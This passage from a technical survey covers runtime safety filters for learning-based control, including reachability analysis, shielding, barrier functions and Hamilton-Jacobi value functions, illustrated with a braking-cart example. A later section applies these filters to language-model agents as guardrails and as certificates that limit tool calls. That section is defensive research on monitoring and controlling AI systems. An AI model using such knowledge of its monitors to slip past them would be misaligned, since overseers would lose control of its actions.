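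Multiplying A by G takes about n²p multiplications for n state variables and p generators. To stop p from growing at every step, programs usually replace the shortest generators with a box that encloses them. If they keep p proportional to n, the time per step grows roughly as n³. Nonlinear systems take longer. Kochdumper and colleagues give a complexity of order n⁵ for their algorithm, so doubling the number of state variables can multiply the time by 32. The time still grows far more slowly than it does on a grid.

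The reachable sets grow with the horizon for two reasons. The first is real uncertainty. A constant disturbance of 0.2 m/s² moves the cart by 0.1t² metres in t seconds, which is 0.4 m after 2 s and 10 m after 10 s. A fallback controller that measures the state and corrects deviations reduces this growth. The second reason is over-approximation error, which can build up because the program encloses a set that is already too large.

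Enclosing the reachable set in an upright box at each step can make the error grow quickly. Suppose the dynamics rotate the state by 45° per step. The smallest upright box around a rotated square has sides 1.41 times as long, so after eight steps, a full turn, the box is 16 times as wide as the true set. A zonotope avoids this error because its generators can rotate with the set. For nonlinear dynamics, however, the program has to replace f with a simpler function and add a bound on the difference. If that function is linear, the bound grows roughly with the square of the set's width. Shorter time steps and splitting the set into pieces reduce the error but take more computation time.

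### Reachable sets that depend on the action

A layer that tests one action at a time learns only whether that action is safe. It can instead compute the reachable set for all actions at once and keep the action as a variable. For the cart, write a = 2α and w = 0.2β, where α and β lie between −1 and 1. The next state is then

d′ = 3 − 0.25α − 0.025β, v′ = 4 + α + 0.1β.

The agent can choose α, but the layer has to allow for every β. The cart can still stop if v′²/3.6 ≤ d′ for the worst disturbance, β = 1, which gives

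α² + 9.1α + 6.1 ≤ 0.

This holds for α up to −0.729, or actions up to −1.46 m/s². The layer can determine all safe actions from this one inequality.

An ordinary zonotope cannot represent the term α², so the analysis has to replace it with its range, 0 to 1, and use the worst value. The condition becomes 9.1α + 7.1 ≤ 0, and the limit falls to −1.56 m/s². Polynomial zonotopes keep such terms because a generator can be multiplied by a product of powers, such as α₁²α₂, instead of a single factor. They can therefore represent curved and non-convex sets.

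*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses ordinary zonotopes and a simplified model in which a few parameters, such as the peak speed, determine the whole trajectory. RTS computes the reachable sets offline for all parameter values. At runtime, it selects the part of these sets that matches the current state, derives the safety conditions from the obstacles and tries random parameters until it finds a safe plan. Every plan ends with the robot braking to a stop, so the previous plan is always available as a fallback. A second controller makes the robot follow the plan, and the sets include a margin for its tracking error. RTS estimates this margin from samples, so the guarantee depends on whether the samples include the worst case.

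Kochdumper and colleagues apply polynomial zonotopes to the robot's full model. They compute the sets offline where possible and search for the safe action closest to the one the agent proposes. The table gives the average time for this search.

| System | State variables | Horizon | Stored sets | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model racecar with lidar | 5 | 2 s | 5 | 140 ms |
| Car in traffic scenarios | 4 | 0.8 s | 60 | 43 ms |
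| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 0.5 s | 256 | 4 ms |

The racecar was a real vehicle with a small onboard processor. Without the layer, the agent drove it into an obstacle; with the layer, the car avoided the obstacle and reached the goal. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, the layer reduced collisions from 10 to 0, and the share of scenarios in which the car reached its goal rose from 95.35% to 96.25%.

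These results are good, but the basic method checks only a fixed horizon and has no terminal set. A car at 30 m/s travels 24 m in 0.8 s and is still moving, so the check does not prove that the car can avoid a collision afterwards. Kochdumper and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest either adding a fail-safe planner or making every plan end in a safe state, as Shao and colleagues do.

For the 3D drone, which has ten state variables, they added a braking phase and compared the two layers directly. The drone flew through 100 simulated tunnels with random obstacles, using an agent that Shao and colleagues had trained. Both layers changed the agent's action on 5,078 of 5,760 steps, or 88%. The average change was 1.13 m/s with polynomial zonotopes and 1.22 m/s with the older method, for speeds of up to 5 m/s. The improvement is small, and because the layer intervenes so often, it determines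 most of the flight.

### Cars among other cars

Standing still is not always safe on a motorway. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, therefore compute a new terminal set whenever they plan. Their layer works with a horizon of 2 s:

1. It predicts all positions that other vehicles could occupy if they obey the traffic rules.
2. It computes a set of states at the end of the horizon from which the car can stay safe forever.
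3. It computes where the car itself could drive without touching the predicted positions.
4. Within this area, it looks for the trajectory closest to the agent's plan that ends in the terminal set.

The fourth step optimises the plan online, as a predictive filter does.

The terminal set consists mainly of states with enough distance to the vehicles ahead and behind. If the car drives at speed v behind a vehicle at speed v_p, and b and b_p are their maximum decelerations, the required distance is

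v²/(2b) − v_p²/(2b_p) + 0.3v,

where 0.3 s is the car's reaction time. At 30 m/s behind a vehicle at 25 m/s, this is 21 m with the 11.5 m/s² that Wang and Althoff assume for maximum braking. Few ordinary cars brake that hard. If the car's own brakes reached only 8 m/s², it would need 38 m, so engineers have to set this parameter separately for each car.

Wang and Althoff tested the layer on 2,816 scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways. To test the layer alone, they first replaced the agent with random actions. The car never caused a collision. It reached its goal in 24% of scenarios and ran out of time in 47%. In 18%, the layer could not verify any trajectory from the initial state, and in the remaining 12% other vehicles caused a collision, probably in part because the recorded vehicles follow their original paths and cannot react to the car.

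The layer was too slow for real driving because one computation took 473 ms on average and the car needs a new plan every 400 ms. Predicting the other vehicles took 185 ms and finding the drivable area 107 ms. Wang and Althoff attribute part of the delay to Python code and expect a pure C++ version to be faster. They had already sped up the computation of the convex terminal set that the optimiser needs by cutting off a curved edge with a straight line. This takes 2 ms, compared with 186 ms for a general method, and keeps 92% of the set's area.

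### Predicting the neural network itself

In *Case Study*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) simulated a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, turning left in a walled area. The neural network steering it had learned by imitating 100 expert trajectories, not by reinforcement learning, and had never encountered obstacles. Every 0.2 s, a program called POLAR-Express enclosed the network and the robot's motion in polynomials with error bounds to compute the reachable set, which covers where the robot could go if the network stayed in control. If this set touched an obstacle, a second controller took over and steered around it.

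Looking further ahead made the layer more cautious, as the table shows.

| Steps predicted | Time under the second controller | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.0 s | 27.0% |
| 15 | 22.4 s | 27.9% |
| 20 | 25.2 s | 30.6% |
| 30 | 29.0 s | 32.5% |

By these figures, a whole run took about 78 s with 10 steps and 89 s with 30. Yang and colleagues explain that the longer prediction finds obstacles earlier, but its accumulated error triggers unnecessary switches. It also takes longer to compute. Even with 10 steps, the average time stayed below 0.2 s only for polynomials up to degree 3.

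The robot avoided the obstacles in the simulations, but the check does not include the second controller, which Yang and colleagues assume always steers the robot to safety. To turn their check into a proof, an engineer would have to predict the robot's motion under one action of the network followed by the second controller, and verify that it ends in a terminal set.

### Simulating a single trajectory

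If there is no disturbance and the layer knows the exact state, the reachable set at each moment is a single point, so the layer only has to simulate the proposed action followed by the fallback manoeuvre. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses this idea for robots with known, deterministic dynamics. The method, model predictive shielding, executes the agent's action if the simulated trajectory reaches the terminal set safely, and the fallback action otherwise. Simulation is fast even for complicated nonlinear models. On the undisturbed cart, it gives the exact limit, −0.94 m/s².

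With disturbances, an unsafe action can look safe in a single simulation. Starting from (5, 4), the simulated cart accelerates at −1 m/s² for half a second, then brakes fully and stops 6 cm before the wall. But if the disturbance is +0.2 m/s² throughout, the cart is moving at 3.6 m/s after half a second, with 3.1 m left. It needs 3.6 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s even under full braking.

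Several methods extend the simulation to uncertain dynamics. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) treats the disturbance as random and notes that absolute safety is then impossible in general. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* requires that the fallback controller can recover the system with high probability at every step, and bounds the total risk by adding up the risks permitted at each step. To guarantee a total risk of at most 1% per hour at two decisions per second, the designer could permit a risk of only about 1.4 in a million per step. Simulating a longer recovery does not change this bound. It makes the layer less restrictive up to a certain length, beyond which it only adds computing time.

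### Gatekeeper and backup barrier functions

Model predictive shielding always assumes that the fallback starts after the next step. Gatekeeper, another filter of this kind, also tries later starting times. It simulates the agent for several seconds, then the fallback, and looks for the longest period of agent control after which the fallback still works. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) formalises the method. The system follows the committed trajectory, which is the last one that passed the check, until a new candidate passes, so it stays safe for the same reason as in the proof above. The paper's analysis leaves out disturbances.

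On the cart, gatekeeper accepts the same actions as model predictive shielding, because waiting never makes braking easier. Gatekeeper helps when the fallback is temporarily blocked. For example, a car's fallback might be to change lanes, but another car is alongside. The fallback fails now but will work in three seconds, when the other car has passed. Model predictive shielding rejects the agent's action, while gatekeeper accepts it if driving straight on for three seconds is safe.

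Backup control barrier functions use the simulation to construct a barrier function. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) explain the method in a tutorial, *Backup Control Barrier Functions*. The function h(s) is the smallest safety margin along the simulated fallback trajectory from s, including the margin by which it ends inside the terminal set. If h(s) ≥ 0, the fallback works, so the states with h(s) ≥ 0 form a safe set that does not need to be computed in advance. Chen and colleagues find that this set can be close to the maximal safe set if the fallback is good. For the cart under full braking, the smallest margin is the distance left when it stops, d − v²/4, which is the same function as in the previous section.

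The smallest margin can jump from one point of the trajectory to another, so the layer's quadratic program imposes the barrier condition at many points separately. This makes the layer stricter. After τ seconds of braking, the cart would be d − vτ + τ² metres from the wall, and the condition for that point is

−v − aτ + α(d − vτ + τ²) ≥ 0,

where α is again the rate from the barrier condition. At (5, 4) with α = 1 per second, the condition for the stopping point, τ = 2, permits actions up to −1.5 m/s². The condition for τ = 1 permits only −2, so the layer brakes fully.

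The safe set depends on the terminal set and on how far ahead the layer simulates. A longer simulation enlarges the safe set but takes more time. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) enlarges the terminal set instead, by computing a set of states from which the system can reach it. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the safe set during operation by storing small regions around states along the trajectory, and demonstrates this on a simulated drone that descends through a narrow slot. The basic method checks only the undisturbed trajectory, so *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) extends it to handle disturbances.

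### How often the three methods override the agent

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares the three methods using the same fallback controllers. It proves that gatekeeper accepts the agent's action in every state where model predictive shielding does, if gatekeeper's search includes switching to the fallback after one step. It proves a similar result for backup barrier functions, except at the edge of the region where that method leaves the agent's action unchanged.

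They then simulated two tasks, with five random starting positions each. In the reach-avoid task, a robot must reach a goal at the end of a narrow hallway. A moving obstacle as wide as the hallway passes through repeatedly at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The robot can hide in a side pocket, and its fallback controller drives it there. In the motorway task, a car follows its lane, and its fallback is to change to an empty lane further to the side. Both tasks used ordinary controllers in place of the agent.

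| Method | Hallway: agent's controller kept | Hallway: computing time | Motorway: agent's controller kept | Motorway: computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% of steps | 10.86 ms | 100% | 3.63 ms |
| Gatekeeper, parallel | 87.5% | 1.30 ms | 100% | 2.97 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 1.31 ms | 67.5% | 2.64 ms |
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | 10.33 ms | 60.8% | 27.90 ms |

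In the hallway, the robot reached the goal only with gatekeeper. The other two methods check whether the robot could return to the pocket almost immediately. They sent it back each time the obstacle approached, so it never got far enough. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket for the obstacle's first pass and then travelled on, because it could switch to the fallback later. Near the goal, the fallback controller keeps the robot where it is, so it no longer has to return to the pocket. On the motorway, the other two methods made the car change lanes although its own lane was clear.

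All average times are well below the control periods of 100 ms in the hallway and 50 ms on the motorway. Gatekeeper takes longer in the hallway because it simulates many candidates, but the simulations are independent and can run in parallel.

The size of the gap depends on the tasks, which suit gatekeeper because the fallback is often blocked or unnecessary. Gatekeeper also needs predictions of the obstacle's position further ahead, because in the hallway it simulates up to 10 s under the agent's controller and 12 s under the fallback. If the obstacle could change speed freely, its possible positions would soon fill the hallway, and few late switches would pass the check. Kim, Menon and colleagues add that with a short search horizon, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

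A learning agent poses a further difficulty, because gatekeeper's check covers only the actions it simulated. If the agent explores at random or its policy changes, the action it proposes at the next step may differ from the simulated one. The layer must then check the new action or execute the simulated one. Model predictive shielding avoids this problem because it needs only the action the agent currently proposes.

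## Using a Hamilton-Jacobi value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the failure set, whereas online reachability analysis predicts forward from the current state under one fallback manoeuvre that the designer has chosen. It finds every state from which the worst disturbance could force the system into failure, whatever the controller does. All other states form the maximal safe set. The computation treats the problem as a game in which the controller acts to avoid failure and the disturbance acts to cause it. The solution includes the best fallback controller, so the designer does not have to supply one. Almost all the computation happens offline, and at runtime the safety layer only evaluates the stored value function.

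### The safety value function

The designer first chooses a margin function g(s), which is negative in failure states and at least zero in all others. It usually measures a distance, and for the cart g(s) = d. The value function V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have after starting in s, if the controller plays as well as possible and the disturbance does its worst:

V(s) = max over controllers, min over disturbances, min over all steps k ≥ 0 of g(s_k).

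The smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest margin from the next step on. This gives a recursion:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) }.

The controller commits first, as in the definition of a robust control invariant set, so the maximum stands before the minimum.

To compute V, a program starts with V₀ = g and repeatedly inserts the latest result into the right-hand side. After k rounds, V_k is the smallest margin over the next k periods. For the undisturbed cart at (5, 4), the values are 5, 3.25, 2, 1.25 and 1 m, after which nothing changes, because full braking stops the cart in four periods. In general

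V(d, v) = d − v²/4,

the distance left after full braking. With disturbances of ±0.2 m/s², it becomes d − v²/3.6, and the value at (5, 4) falls from 1 m to 0.56 m. The states with V_k ≥ 0 are exactly the sets Ω_k of the classical backward iteration, so a program that stops too early again leaves unsafe states in the set.

The states with V ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set. If V(s) ≥ 0, the recursion implies that g(s) ≥ 0, so that s is not a failure, and that some action leads to a state with V ≥ 0 under every disturbance. The set is therefore robust control invariant and lies inside C, which makes it a robust safe set. It also contains every other robust safe set, because from any state s in such a set, some controller keeps the margin at zero or above forever, so V(s) ≥ 0.

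Other functions also satisfy the recursion. On the cart's track, the constant −100 does, since the smaller of d and −100 is always −100. This function would label every state unsafe. The true V is the largest solution, and the iteration reaches it because it starts from g and decreases from there.

The method's name comes from the continuous-time version of the recursion. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, give it with the opposite signs. For a horizon that ends at time T, it is

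min{ g(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + max over a of min over w of ∇V·f(s, a, w) } = 0, with V(s, T) = g(s),

where f is now the rate of change of the state. If V settles as the horizon grows, the time derivative disappears. For the cart, ∇V = (1, −v/2) and the state changes at the rate (−v, a), so ∇V·f = −v − va/2. Full braking maximises this expression and makes it zero, as the equation requires.

### Accepting or overriding an action

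At runtime, the layer accepts an action if the worst next value is at least zero:

φ(s, a) = 1 if V(f(s, a, w)) ≥ 0 for all w ∈ W.

Otherwise it executes the action with the highest worst-case next value. At (5, 4), the agent's action of +2 m/s² leads to (2.75, 5), where V = 2.75 − 6.25 = −3.5. The layer therefore brakes at −2 m/s², which leads to (3.25, 3) and keeps the value at 1.

Hsu and colleagues call a filter least restrictive if it overrides only actions that would take the system out of the maximal safe set. On the undisturbed cart, the rule accepts accelerations up to −0.94 m/s², the same limit as the exact containment check. When an action is rejected, the filter brakes fully, although −0.94 m/s² would have been enough.

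A grid solver stores V at grid points, and the layer interpolates between them. With points every 0.1 m/s, the interpolated value for the cart is at most 0.6 mm too low and never too high. Interpolation is far less conservative than a table that stores one acceleration limit per cell. For other systems the interpolated value can be too high, so the layer should require V ≥ ε, with ε at least as large as the interpolation error.

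### Chattering, and the value function as a barrier function

Suppose the agent proposes +2 at every step. The switching layer brakes the cart to a stop 1 m from the wall. One period of full acceleration is now safe, so the layer allows it, but a second would lead to a crash, so the layer brakes fully again. The cart jerks forward twice in this way before it comes to rest touching the wall.

This alternation is called chattering. The safety layer lets the agent's action through away from the boundary of the safe set, and overrides it at the boundary until the agent's action is allowed again. The override is usually as strong as the actuators allow, because if the dynamics are linear in the action, so is ∇V·f, and its maximum lies at a limit of the allowed actions. Chattering doesn't break the safety guarantee, but it wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers.

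The remedy is to use V as a barrier function and require V(s′) ≥ (1 − κ)V(s) under the worst disturbance. The table shows the actions from (5, 4) with κ = 0.2 when the layer executes the largest permitted acceleration.

| Period | Switching (m/s²) | Barrier condition (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1.78 |
| 2 | −2 | −1.76 |
| 3 | −2 | −1.72 |
| 4 | −2 | −1.58 |
| 5 | +2 | −1.01 |
| 6 | −2 | +0.17 |
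| 7 | +2 | −0.19 |
| 8 | −2 | +0.05 |

V always permits at least one action, which a guessed barrier function may not. By the recursion, V(s) never exceeds the best worst-case value at the next state, so some action keeps V from falling, which satisfies the condition for every κ.

The barrier condition has a price of its own, since it rejects some actions that the least restrictive rule accepts.

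### More than a few state variables

The Hamilton-Jacobi method gives the exact answer for any nonlinear system whose value function a computer can calculate. Ganai and colleagues report that grid solvers work in practice for at most six state variables, while Krasowski and colleagues put the limit at about four. The early experiments in the survey's list were correspondingly small. Akametalu and colleagues (2014) applied the method to safe reinforcement learning with four state variables, and Fisac and colleagues (2018) used a two-variable model to control drones in winds of bounded strength. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, still gives the grid solver as the reason four of the dissertation's five methods work only for low-dimensional robot models.

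Decomposition splits the system into parts with fewer variables. For example, a drone may move independently along two horizontal axes, with a position and a speed for each. If it has to stay inside a rectangular room, the designer can solve two problems with two variables each and use the smaller of the two values. This is exact because the drone leaves the room as soon as it crosses a wall along either axis. If it has to avoid a pillar, it collides only when both coordinates lie within the pillar's range. The larger value then gives a conservative safe set, since it contains only states from which the drone can stay out of that range along a single axis forever.

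Splitting the problem by obstacle can overestimate safety. A robot may be able to avoid either of two people but not both, so the smaller of the two values can be too high. Derajić combines pairwise values this way for a varying number of moving obstacles, and correctly calls the results barrier candidates, since they may not be valid barrier functions.

Neural solvers replace the grid with a network, so memory depends on the size of the network instead of the number of grid points. The best known is DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021. It samples states and times at random and trains the network until it nearly satisfies the continuous-time equation at those samples. But a small error at the samples does not bound the error elsewhere, so the network may give an unsafe state a positive value. The proof therefore does not apply until someone has verified the learned value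 function.

Derajić scales to 13 state variables by using a different source of training data. Because the best action usually lies at a corner of the set of allowed actions, a program can search a finite tree of corner actions and use the safety values it finds as labels. In most of these methods, the network outputs a nonnegative correction, which the layer subtracts from the directly computed margin g to estimate V. A state inside a detected obstacle therefore never counts as safe, whatever errors the network makes. For the cart, the correct correction is v²/4. If the network returned zero, the method would still reject positions behind the wall, but it would accept +2 at (5, 4), so the construction only guards against accepting states that are already inside a detected obstacle.

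Reinforcement learning can also estimate V from experience, without equations for the dynamics. A separate agent from the one that performs the task learns V. This agent usually learns a function Q(s, a), the value of taking action a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards, together with a policy that maximises it. The survey lists results with up to 112 state variables, mostly lidar readings. However, five of its seven entries without a model of the dynamics assume no disturbance, so the methods that handle more state variables often solve an easier problem.

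The learning algorithms also need a recursion with a single solution, and the constant −100 has shown that the original one has several. The usual replacement includes a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Even when solved exactly, the discounted value is never below the true V, so its errors are always on the unsafe side. The cart at (3.5, 4) is half a metre too close to stop, so its true value is −0.5. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is about +0.2, and a layer that used it would classify the state as safe. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is −0.43, which has the correct sign. Learning errors add to this discounting error.

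### Proving or calibrating a learned value

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, restore the proof for small systems. They don't try to show that the network equals the true Q. With the signs used here, two conditions are enough:

1. If Q(s, a) ≥ 0, then s is not a failure state.
2. If Q(s, a) ≥ 0, then the next state s′ has an action a′ with Q(s′, a′) ≥ 0.

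By induction, a system that starts with an approved action always has another approved action and never fails. The layer evaluates Q directly at the proposed action, so it needs no model at runtime, although the verification still requires one.

A mixed-integer solver searches for a state and action that violate either condition. Li and colleagues avoid searching over a′ by training a second network to propose it, and this network can also serve as the fallback controller. Each violation becomes new training data, and the cycle repeats. In earlier work, such training tended to shrink the safe set until it was empty. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's architecture. Over a short step, V changes by roughly its gradient times the action, and ordinary networks represent products poorly. Li and colleagues therefore use a network with two branches and multiply their outputs.

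The new network passed verification on four tasks: a double integrator (essentially the cart, but able to reverse), its two-dimensional version, a unicycle and a robot arm. The verified sets had sizes between 0.47 and 0.69, apparently as shares of the space examined, while an ordinary network's verified set was empty on all four tasks. These results are proofs, but they cover only deterministic systems with at most six inputs to the network, a size that grid solvers can nearly handle.

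For larger systems, researchers use statistical methods instead. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, trained five neural networks as value functions for a system with ten state variables, in which a car overtakes another vehicle while a third approaches from the front. The networks differ only in their random initial weights.

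They then calibrated each network with conformal prediction. They took one state from each of 10,000 simulated runs, ran the learned safe policy from there, and measured how much the network had overestimated the resulting value. The safety margin is a quantile q of these errors, and the layer accepts an action if V(s′) − q is positive. The ensemble accepts an action if at least one member does, and otherwise follows the safe policy of the member with the highest calibrated value.

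| Layer | Runs with a collision or road departure, of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| Worst single network | 11 |
| Best single network | 1 |
| Average of the five networks | about 4 |
| Ensemble | 2 |

The ensemble's advantage is that the designer does not need to know in advance which network is good. The difference between 1 and 2 failures is too small to be meaningful with so few runs.

The worst network also had the largest margin q. This margin made the layer intervene earlier, which activated the learned policy in situations that were rare in its training, and it drove badly in them. A larger margin, which should make a layer safer, can therefore cause collisions when the fallback is learned. Earlier intervention can't cause a collision when the value function is exact.

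The same problem undermines the calibration, since the margin changes which states the car visits, and these may no longer resemble the calibration data. Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which they run the finished layer from N random starting states and count the failures, k. The probability of a safe run then follows a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. For 2 failures in 50 runs, its mean is 94% and its 5th percentile is 88%. This result covers whole runs and doesn't depend on the networks being correct, but it holds only for this combination of driver, layer and traffic, so a new version of the agent needs a new set of runs.

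In *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025), Tabbara and colleagues also combine learning with the barrier condition. They train a network for a value function suited to that condition, correct its safe set with conformal prediction, and find the closest safe action with a quadratic program. The method addresses both chattering and learning errors, and gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

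### Safety filters that work from camera images

A few variables cannot describe the state of a robot that handles dishes, and a failure such as spilling a glass is hard to express as a distance. Latent safety filters instead use a neural network's internal representation as the state. In the version that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced in 2025, an encoder turns camera images into a vector called the latent state. A world model, which is a network trained on recorded experience, predicts how actions change this vector, and the value function is trained on these predictions. A follow-up, AnySafe, lets the user specify which failure to avoid by providing an example image.

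In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) let the user state the constraint in words, such as "avoid the wine bottle". They train a single Q function in simulation on the output of an existing robot model's encoder, which processes the camera images, the sentence and the arm's position together. If Q rejects the proposed action, the filter samples alternatives from its safe policy and from near the original proposal, then executes the passing action closest to that proposal. The controllers in the test ignore the constraint, and each layer ran in the same 50 scenes.

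| Task | Measure | No filter | Filter with camera images | Filter with exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block past obstacles | collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| | task success | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Wipe a table | collisions | 84% | 72% | 48% |
| | dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 9% |
| Stack three blocks in order | correct order | 0% | 80% | 82% |
| | task success | 0% | 52% | 48% |

The filter responds to the sentence. In scenes with two objects, the arm hit the forbidden one in 26% of runs and touched the permitted one in 74% when moving a block. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, collisions rose to 52%. The column with exact positions shows that perfect perception did not lower the collision rate in the first task. Better cameras or encoders alone would therefore not make this filter safe, because its value function or safe policy is also at fault.

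Training also needs a way to label failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on labelling images, and the best one recognised only 56% of the failures, though it labelled 95% of the harmless scenes correctly. They instead used distances from the simulator, which aren't available in a real kitchen.

*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses one value function for robots with different arms. The latent state contains one vector per moving part, describing the part's position, speed and surroundings, so the same network works for arms with six or seven joints. In simulations of five two-armed robots on five tasks, the filter reduced the collision rate from 64.1% to 39.8% on robots used in training and to 49.8% on robots that were not. On one of the unfamiliar robots, the rate rose from 51.6% to 56%.

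CrossSafe uses a discount factor of 0.9 at 25 decisions per second, so a margin one second ahead enters the value with a weight of only about 7%. A full evaluation takes 73 ms on a data-centre graphics processor, almost twice the control period of 40 ms. The simulator can pause until the evaluation finishes, but a real arm would keep moving.

None of these image-based filters offers a proof, and collision rates of 40% or more rule them out as the last line of defence.

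### Carrying the method over to generative AI

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) proposed the same game for chatbots and other generative models. Their example is a child who asks how to make popcorn. "Take a bowl" is harmless on its own, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave two steps later. A filter that looks ahead would change the sentence to "take a microwave-safe bowl". The position paper *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) criticises guardrails that judge each generation step separately, because they may detect a bad outcome only when it is already certain.

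In the proposal, the user takes the place of the disturbance, and a set of plausible user actions replaces W. Bajcsy and Fisac prove a filter theorem like that of Hsu and colleagues, which holds as long as the user stays within the assumed set. The failure set consists of internal states in which the AI judges that a failure may have occurred, so the theorem doesn't rule out harms that the model fails to recognise. Much therefore depends on how developers specify failure, for which Bajcsy and Fisac suggest explicit rules, the model's own common sense, direct user feedback and needs inferred from a user's behaviour.

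Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built such a filter, ReGuard, for agents based on language models. ReGuard is a small language model with one billion parameters that learns a Q function over text. The margins come from the simulated outcome instead of the wording. In the driving task, an agent reads a description of the road and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. In the shopping task, the margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. ReGuard also supplies a recovery action, which matters in tasks like driving, where refusing to answer, the usual response of a guardrail, doesn't get the car around an obstacle.

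When ReGuard chose the actions, 18.8% of the drives failed. The failure rate was 13.2% for a version with access to the exact positions and 55.6% for the best alternative without that access. General models given only a prompt did worse, though newer models may do better. GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting failed in 59.4% of the drives. In the shopping task, ReGuard kept the total within budget from seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o.

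In a third task, ReGuard only advised a simulated human driver. It intervened in 62% of the steps and reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%.

ReGuard's monitor is too optimistic. It detected only 56% of the driving actions from which ReGuard's own recovery policy could not save the car. Its recursion also averages over what might happen next, whereas Bajcsy and Fisac assume the worst-case user behaviour. According to Pandya and colleagues, the method is also limited because training needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably and each filter enforces one fixed requirement.

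A guarantee is possible when the state is much simpler. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe a software agent's situation by a few true-or-false facts, for example whether it has write access. This removes the continuous state space, so the method is a relative of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with the same backward recursion but a different value. Here V_k(s) is the highest probability of harm within k steps that any agent behind the layer could cause:

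V_k(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′).

Baheri and Wei now treat the agent as the adversary, so the result holds for any language model. They estimate the probabilities P from logs and use the worst values compatible with the data. They then forbid tool calls one by one until the risk is below a chosen limit.

| | Bajcsy and Fisac | Pandya and colleagues, shopping | Baheri and Wei |
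|---|---|---|---|
| State | the model's representation of the conversation | a representation of the web page's text | a list of true-or-false facts |
| Action | the next word or sentence | a text command | a type of tool call |
| Dynamics | the network that updates the representation | a simulated shop | transition probabilities estimated from logs |
| Uncertainty | the worst plausible user | an average over outcomes | the worst probabilities the logs allow |
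| Failure | a state the AI judges harmful | a total above 50 dollars | a harmful, irreversible call |

In a file-system sandbox, seven agents, six of them based on open-weight language models, caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. The certificate holds only if the listed facts include everything that affects what happens next, engineers know every possible result of each call, and handing control to a human is always safe. The last assumption is reasonable for a file system but not for Pandya and colleagues' car.

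The certificate also needs a lot of data. Suppose the logs cover 100 combinations of state and call, the required confidence is 95%, and one call can have either a harmful or a harmless result. After 1,000 harmless uses of that call, the formula's upper bound on the risk is still 6.4% per use. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 41,000 uses without harm.

Other researchers apply these ideas inside the language model while it generates text. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) uses reachability in the model's latent space to detect and redirect harmful output early, and *BarrierSteer* (2026) steers the model using learned barrier functions.

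## Using a predictive safety filter based on model predictive control

A controller based on model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to find the best sequence of actions for the next N steps, subject to constraints. It executes only the first action, measures the new state and solves the problem again.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) uses MPC only to find the smallest safe change to the agent's action. The agent performs the task, which an ordinary MPC controller would do itself. The method extends their earlier scheme for linear systems, *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018). A predictive filter searches for a new fallback manoeuvre at every step, whereas online reachability analysis usually checks one that the designer fixed in advance.

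### The optimisation problem

Suppose the system is in state s and the agent proposes the action a_agent. Hats mark planned quantities, and Ω_T is the terminal set. Without disturbances, the filter solves

minimise |â₀ − a_agent|² over â₀, …, â_{N−1}

subject to

- ŝ₀ = s
- ŝ_{i+1} = f(ŝ_i, â_i, 0) for i = 0, …, N − 1
- ŝ_i ∈ C and â_i is an allowed action for i = 0, …, N − 1
- ŝ_N ∈ Ω_T.

The filter then executes â₀. If a feasible plan starts with the agent's action, the minimum is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged. The later actions don't appear in the objective. They are needed only to confirm that a safe continuation exists, so they can be as abrupt as the actuators allow.

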